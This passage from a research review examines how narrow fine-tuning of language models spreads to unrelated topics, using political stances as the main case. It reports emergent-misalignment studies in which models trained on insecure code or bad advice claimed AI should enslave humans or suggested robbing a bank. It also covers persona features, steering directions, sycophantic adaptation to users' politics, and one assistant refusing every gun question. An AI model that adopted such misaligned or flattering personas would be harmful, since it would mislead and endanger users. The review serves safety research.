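The pattern of multipliers did not carry over well from one model to another. When the researchers took the pattern from another model and adjusted only its overall strength, it predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 comparisons. The persona effects carried over better. Predicting one trained model's effects from another's typically gave 47 per cent less squared error than predicting no effect. This is consistent with Hunter and colleagues' finding that the same fine-tuning on other models gave the best forecast of spillover.

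A persona statement had much less influence when the prompt said a lot about the person. In the base models, a single trait inside a full profile kept only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had alone. A trait that raised the probability of an answer from 50 to 73 per cent by itself would raise it to between 50.5 and 52.5 per cent inside such a profile. Graham and colleagues shifted many of GPT-4.1's opinions by training it on 200 economics answers, although the model already had a well-defined character as an assistant. That character may therefore not weaken a narrow trained stance in the way a full profile weakens a single line in a prompt.

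Prompted personas also predict real people's opinions poorly. On American survey questions, the models correctly predicted which way two groups differed only 57 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning gives a model a persona, its answers to loosely related questions may therefore reflect a distorted picture of such a person, and a test that expects the human pattern could miss the change.

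### Following the user's politics

A conversation can also change a model's answers by revealing who the user is. In Timoneda's audit of six assistants, only Grok adapted its answers about guns to what users had said about abortion. Timoneda randomly assigned the users' scripted views, on a five-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, so differences between the answers must come from what the users had said.

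The result for the other assistants is striking because the script made the connection unusually easy. Just before the question about guns, the user had asked the assistant to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal, so the assistant's estimate was already in the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed the user on abortion about as strongly as Grok did (0.79 points per step on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.73 for Grok), but did not do so on guns. Gemma refused every question about guns, so it gave no position that could shift.

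Timoneda calls the effect on the gun answers spillover, but nobody changed the models' weights. Grok adapted to what it inferred about the user, which can easily look like a stance of its own. When Grok took a position with strongly conservative users, its answers on abortion averaged 0.07, where 0 means illegal in all cases. When the user had revealed nothing, it refused to take a position 98 per cent of the time, and its few answers averaged 5. A researcher who had only the conversations with conservatives would conclude that Grok firmly opposes abortion, and might then attribute its answers about guns to the same outlook.

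Fine-tuning could make this confusion more likely. All six assistants adapted to the user's taste on the subject of pineapple on pizza, so those that don't adapt to users' politics are capable of it, and presumably don't because of how their developers trained them. Further training on any subject might weaken the effect of that training, since Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards its base version. The model would then agree more often with whatever politics it detected in a test prompt, without having acquired a new opinion.

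Experimenters can rule this out by asking each test question in a new conversation, so that the model can't infer anything about the user from earlier questions about abortion. They can also repeat the questions with users who reveal opposite politics. A model with a trained stance against gun control should lean against it with both users, while a model that follows the user should lean the way each user does.

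## What happens inside the model

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers on others. You can't tell from the answers alone how this happens, so researchers also study activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes and generates text. Most of this work is about emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples, and very little of it is about stances.

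### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20 per cent of the time, compared with zero before the training. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. But Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

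The controls help narrow down the cause. Copies trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did copies trained to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also trained copies on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. These copies did not show similar misalignment, so the researchers suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

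The educational control may not work in every model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the plain insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training to undo. This suggests that the loss of safety training doesn't fully explain the effect, although Hunter and colleagues found that models drift towards their base versions during fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues had to place their questions inside a web program because the base model answered everything with code. Some of its answers could count as either insecure code or a hostile remark, so its exact rate of misalignment is uncertain.

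### From harmful examples to contested opinions

If a model infers an author from its training examples, insecure code would suggest malice, because a hidden flaw harms the person who asked for help and hardly any honest programmer would put one in thousands of answers. An argument against abortion would suggest only which side of a political divide the author is on, since millions of well-meaning people are on each side. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but this difference makes it a poor guide to how large the effects of training on a stance would be.

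The model may also disagree with what it learns to write. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. It builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more prone to "evil" behaviour. If this conflict matters, training a left-leaning model to take conservative positions could have side effects that training it to take liberal ones would not. However, the mathematics finding may not carry over to contested opinions, because a model can often check a proof, but an opinion needn't contradict anything it knows.

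Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested a case between insecure code and a contested opinion. The training data paired open questions about taste, in areas such as music and architecture, with harmless answers that expressed unpopular preferences. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on the questions from the insecure-code research. A copy trained to express popular preferences just as forcefully did so notably less often, so a new habit of stating preferences can't explain the whole effect. Unpopular preferences had the effect even when the answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length. Woodruff found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

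Woodruff concludes that the unpopularity of the preferences is responsible. But the idea for the experiment came from seeing that already misaligned models tended to like unpopular things, and the chosen tastes may suggest a particular character, such as someone who enjoys provoking people. One reader of the post proposed having the model express the same tastes sheepishly, which would suggest a person who just happens to like them. Another pointed out that harmful answers are usually unpopular too, so the model may have learned only to say unpopular things. Testing the effect with harmful advice that most people approve of, and with good advice that most people dislike, would help decide between these explanations.

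If unpopularity matters, the effect of a stance could depend on how people regard it as well as on what it asserts. Training a model on a position it associates with disreputable people might also lead it to adopt some of their other traits. Respectable positions can have spillover effects too. The right-leaning economics answers used by Graham and colleagues were defensible, but training on them still led to extreme answers about social groups.

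### A character inferred from the answers

On the persona account, which Marks and colleagues set out, each training answer is evidence about the speaker. An invented example shows how this could carry a stance from abortion to guns. Suppose a model has learned from human writing that 60 per cent of people who oppose abortion also oppose gun control, compared with 25 per cent of people who support abortion rights. Before fine-tuning, it answers as if the speaker had a 10 per cent chance of being an opponent of abortion. Its probability of opposing gun control is then

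$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.285$$

Training against abortion raises the 10 per cent to nearly 100, so the model opposes gun control about 60 per cent of the time. Training for abortion rights lowers the 10 per cent to nearly zero, but opposition to gun control falls only slightly, to 25 per cent. The account therefore predicts unequal effects when the starting model already leans one way. It also predicts that the model's opposition to gun control should not exceed the level it has learned to associate with opponents of abortion, although that association may be a caricature.

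OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers evidence that GPT-4o contains something like a misaligned character. The researchers trained the model to give wrong information about one subject, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank. The researchers examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into many separate features, each a direction that people can often interpret.

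One feature became notably more active after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in a story. Adding this feature to the original model's activations made its answers misaligned. Subtracting it from the activations of fine-tuned models almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in one trained on bad legal information. The method is crude, since adding enough of the feature to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent.

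The researchers also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, using only 120 examples of secure code. Needing so few examples would make sense if the first training mostly strengthened a character the model already had, because the second training would only have to weaken it again. But any single change that affects many answers would be easy to reverse, whether or not it represents a character.

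Nadaf tested whether the spread depends on a representation that exists before fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, the differences in activations came from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf extracted the four main directions in which the activations differed. The sets of directions overlapped heavily across subjects, scoring 0.51 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets about 0.0008.

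Nadaf then trained the model on narrow bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. None of its answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after normal training and 27.5 per cent after training with random directions removed instead. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent.

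However, removing the directions also seems to have stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained subject fell from 0.90 to zero, and if it never learned the narrow behaviour, it had nothing to spread to other subjects. A model that still gave reckless advice in the trained subject but nowhere else would be better evidence. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, as the model wrote its answers, about a third of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may come from other processes in the model, or removing the directions this late may be less effective.

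The persona account also predicts that bad advice on several subjects will have more effect than the same amount on one, because it is better evidence of a reckless character. Nadaf's results are mixed. Training on bad advice about four subjects raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 128 units, 12.6 more than the rise from adding together the weight changes of four separately trained copies. But training on harmless data about four subjects raised it by 115. The model gave misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time after training on bad advice about four subjects and 15.4 per cent on average after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance.

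*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may damage a model's ability to portray different characters, as well as making it favour a bad one. The researchers had models answer questionnaires in the roles of diverse people, and their results suggest that harmful training made the portrayals cruder. If stance training did the same, a model trained to oppose abortion might exaggerate the views of both sides when asked to play them. Its more extreme answers about guns would then come partly from a loss of skill, and a copy trained to support abortion rights should show the same loss.

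### Which judgements move together

A character could affect many answers by changing how the model relates one concept to another. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They then measured 33 contrasts, such as good and bad, soft and hard, or feminine and masculine. For each contrast, they computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between the words in ten opposed pairs. The alignment of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

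Without an instruction, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was almost unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad", with a correlation of 0.02. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" (0.75), and under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" tended to be closer to "good" (0.79). Gender associations changed much less. Under the conservative persona, "masculine" was weakly aligned with "strong" (0.18) and "good" (0.11), and under the liberal persona, "feminine" was weakly aligned with "us" (0.19).

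To test whether these alignments affect judgements, the researchers pushed the activations along one direction while the model judged words on another. For example, they pushed towards "hard" while the model said whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad". They measured this side effect for 1,056 combinations, averaging each over 1,000 words. The table gives the correlation between the side effects and the directions' alignments.

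| Alignments from | Side effects under liberal persona | Side effects under conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| A helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Differences in how closely the two personas align concepts also predicted the differences between their side effects, with a correlation of 0.69. So when a persona brings two concepts closer together, pushing one affects the other more.

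The persona explains only part of the pattern. The conservative persona's own alignments account for about 55 per cent of the variation in side effects under that persona, and even the liberal persona's alignments account for 32 per cent of it. Earlier work that Kozlowski and colleagues build on found that alignment strongly predicts side effects in models without a persona. Judgements can evidently move together because their directions are aligned, and a persona changes some of those alignments.

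The study used prompts and direct changes to activations, not fine-tuning, but one of its results gives some reason to expect similar changes from training. The researchers trained small word models from scratch on liberal or conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these models correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between the prompted personas in eight language models. However, these collections of partisan text contain far more associations than a few hundred answers about abortion, so the same measurements on an opposite-stance pair would be better evidence.

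### Spread without a character

Fine-tuning can also affect unrelated answers simply because they depend on the same weights. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the new output for an input $x$ is approximately

$$f_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) + J_x\Delta$$

where $J_x$ lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. Imagine a model with only two weights. An abortion question has sensitivities (1, 0), a gun question (0.6, 0.8) and a pronoun question (0, 1). Training has to raise the output for the abortion question by 1. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method of the first section, does this by changing the weights by (1, 0). The output for the gun question then rises by 0.6, and the output for the pronoun question stays the same.

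A change of (1, −0.75) would also produce the right answer on abortion, and it would leave the answer on guns unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, though it would change the answer on pronouns. Gradient descent doesn't find this solution because training on the abortion data doesn't change the second weight. A model can therefore have enough capacity to learn a stance without spillover and still learn it with spillover.

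Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, turn this idea into a lower bound. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some other set of inputs, and prove that under certain conditions

$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here $r_0$ is the model's error on the training examples before fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is the greatest sensitivity of its training outputs to a change in the weights, and $c$ is a constant. This form sets a scaling factor to 1. The overlap $\gamma$ measures how much the training directions, those in which the training examples can initially push the weights, affect the other inputs. Its square, $\gamma^2$, is the average squared effect of a unit step in the training direction that affects those inputs least. The invented example has only one training direction, so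 $\gamma$ is 0.6 for the gun question and zero for the pronoun question.

If $\gamma$ is above zero, training that corrects the errors must also change the other outputs. Keeping the weights close to their starting values doesn't necessarily help, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. In experiments with a small network, penalizing weight changes made them smaller but did not eliminate spillover.

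It is unclear how much this bound implies for language models. The proof assumes training on squared error, whereas fine-tuning normally uses the log-probability loss described in the first section. The bound also depends on the least influential training direction, so it weakens as the number of examples grows and may guarantee almost nothing for several hundred answers. Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on linear models and small networks.

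One test provides little evidence about how spillover changes between topics as different as abortion and film recommendations. Spillover appeared to increase with distance from the training data, but the test increased that distance by giving the other inputs a wider spread of values. In a linear model, larger inputs automatically produce larger changes in the output.

The bound also limits the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't explain why training on right-leaning economics moved answers on crime to the right. Under the linear approximation, reversing the desired change on the training questions also reverses every side effect, so two copies trained on opposite stances should move in opposite directions. Which copy moves to the right on crime still depends on the sensitivities, which the model acquired from human writing. The persona account and the geometric account could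 therefore both be true, if political questions overlap because the same weights represent the kind of person who is speaking.

Awasthi and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century. Overlap could explain why the unrelated answers changed, but the model taking on a nineteenth-century character explains why they changed in that particular way.

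Two studies of language models support the idea of overlap. In one, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on different questions before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers to those questions would become. They also found that the more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them.

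Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A step on insecure code increased this preference by about 7 per cent more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose, as the persona account predicts. But once Nadaf adjusted for the size of the changes, a step on ordinary harmless conversation increased it more than a step on insecure code did. Most of the initial increase was therefore unrelated to malice, which is a reason to use a neutral control for measurements inside a model too.

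### Familiar formats and uniform data

Training may also tie a behaviour to the form of the training prompts. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to continue sequences of numbers, using answers from a model instructed to be evil, which often included numbers with bad associations such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same kind of opening and closing instructions as the training prompts. For models trained on insecure code, asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every case, even in models that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions.

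Differences in format could mislead someone who compares two applied tasks. Stance datasets usually consist of short questions with written answers. A request for a film recommendation has much the same form, while a pronoun benchmark may ask for a multiple-choice letter. If fine-tuning changed only the film recommendations, the cause could be the format rather than how much room each task leaves for opinion. Testing both tasks in both formats would settle this.

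Format also matters when a developer dilutes the training data with ordinary data to limit spillover. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues found that dilution can remove misalignment on general tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the training data. Dilution removed about nine tenths of the average shift in Graham and colleagues' right-leaning economics model. Some of that lost shift might reappear if the questions about crime looked more like the economics questions.

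Narrow training may also add something to a model's activations whatever text it is reading. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models built from seven starting models. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text much like its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice brought up high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

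An investigating model with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. Without them, it did so in 39 per cent, even when it could send the models 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to uniform data. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making text about baking more likely in every context. When they removed the trace, the models predicted their training data less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. Training a model as a general assistant left few traces or none. Spillover from a few hundred answers on one topic could therefore be partly an artefact of researchers' uniform datasets, and developers who train on more varied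 data might see less of it.

A constant trace doesn't fully explain the political experiments, because it should also be present when the model answers the control questions about hobbies, and Graham and colleagues found no political shift there. The trace may have been present without affecting the score, since answers about hobbies have little political content. Comparing two copies trained on opposite stances should cancel the part of the trace that comes from the topic, which both copies share, and leave any part that reflects the side taken.

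Mixing in ordinary data can reduce spillover, but one of the models also learned the planted facts less well. This makes the reduction harder to interpret, because the model may simply have learned less.

### How spread depends on learning

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely a behaviour's spread to other subjects follows how much the model learned it in the trained subject. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights, from four families, to give unsafe advice or to flatter users. For unsafe advice, the training data covered either medicine or extreme sports, and the tests also covered cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself and social advice. The researchers varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, then compared how often each model showed the behaviour inside and outside the trained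 subject.

The two rates followed a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 98 per cent about 2. The relation is

$$\text{probit}(p_{out}) = a + b \times \text{probit}(p_{in})$$

Suppose $a$ is −1.5 and $b$ is 1. If a model gives unsafe advice 84 per cent of the time in the trained subject, its value outside that subject is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which corresponds to a rate of about 31 per cent. If the rate inside the subject is 50 per cent, the rate outside is about 7 per cent. The last column shows the results with the slope halved.

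| Rate in trained subject | Rate outside, slope 1 | Rate outside, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 84 per cent | 31 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 69 per cent | 31 per cent |

In this example, as the behaviour's rate in the trained subject rises from 84 to 98 per cent, its rate outside that subject more than doubles. A test of lightly trained models could therefore easily miss a behaviour that would spread widely after more training.

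For each pair of subjects in the researchers' main results, one line fitted all five models well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predicting a model they had left out of the fit was harder, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of only 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

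Changing the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. These settings reduced spread by weakening what the model learned. This fits the weaker spillover that Graham and colleagues saw after lighter training of Gemma-3, although they did not test for a line. The rank of low-rank adaptation made little difference to the line's slope. In one Qwen model, the slopes for low-rank and full training differed by at most 0.13.

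The slope for unsafe advice depended on which layers training could change. From medicine to do-it-yourself, it was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Models trained in the last layers could learn the unsafe medical advice well and still give unsafe advice less often on other subjects. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained, and its rate outside the training subject was close to its rate within it. That may be because a model can flatter a user in the same way on any subject, whereas unsafe advice requires different content for cooking and for medicine.

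The line fits more than one explanation of the spread. Suppose that training gives the behaviour a push $s$ in the trained subject and $ks$ elsewhere, and that the behaviour has to overcome thresholds $t_{in}$ and $t_{out}$. If chance variation between answers follows a normal curve, then $p_{in} = \Phi(s - t_{in})$ and $p_{out} = \Phi(ks - t_{out})$, where $\Phi$ converts a position on the normal curve back into a rate. Eliminating $s$ gives

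$$\text{probit}(p_{out}) = k \times \text{probit}(p_{in}) + k\,t_{in} - t_{out}$$

This is a straight line with slope $k$, and it would look the same whether the push came from a character, from overlapping weights or from a constant trace.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the effect of training different layers reveals where a character is located in the model. They added a direction for unsafe advice to the activations at one layer at a time. This worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. So the layer where researchers can most easily trigger a behaviour doesn't explain how training different layers affects its spread.

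The experiments on unsafe advice did not test stances, which may behave differently. Unsafe advice is rare in all subjects before training, while a model may already support gun control 80 per cent of the time and be neutral on abortion. Training it to support or oppose abortion would have to move both rates from those starting points, and training in one direction might follow a different line from training in the other.

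### What each account predicts for films and pronouns

If one copy of a model is trained to support abortion rights and another to oppose them, the accounts lead to different predictions about which films each copy will recommend and how each will read an ambiguous pronoun, as in the sentence about the developer and the designer.

| Account | Film recommendations | Ambiguous pronouns |
|---|---|---|
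| Inferred character | The copies move towards the tastes of each side, even for films about sailing | A small difference at most, and only if one side reads gender more stereotypically |
| Overlapping weights | The copies move in opposite directions wherever the sensitivities overlap, not necessarily towards anyone's tastes | A difference is possible without any change in views on gender |
| Format of the prompts | More change when the request resembles the training questions | More change in written answers than in a choice of letters |
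| Trace of uniform data | Both copies suggest more films about pregnancy or abortion | Little difference between the copies, though the topic may intrude |

All four accounts predict little change on an unambiguous pronoun, because one reading is nearly certain beforehand. The persona account allows at most a small effect even on ambiguous pronouns, since an explicit instruction to embrace misogyny had only a modest effect in the study by Mackraz and colleagues. Kozlowski and colleagues also found only weak associations between masculinity and strength under the conservative persona.

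The predictions based on overlap are the easiest to check in advance. Researchers could calculate how one small training step on the abortion answers would change the odds that the model picks each film or each reading of a pronoun, then train the model and compare. In Nadaf's experiments, a forecast from the first step correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change after training, though mostly because some questions are easier to move than others, whatever the training data. Subtracting the forecast for one stance from the forecast for the other would remove much of this shared effect. If the remaining difference predicted which films' odds changed, but the changes matched neither side's tastes, overlap would be a better explanation than a character.

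The probit line is a reason to test several strengths of training instead of one. If the pronoun score stayed flat from weak training to strong, that would be much better evidence that the stance doesn't affect that task than a single null result would be.
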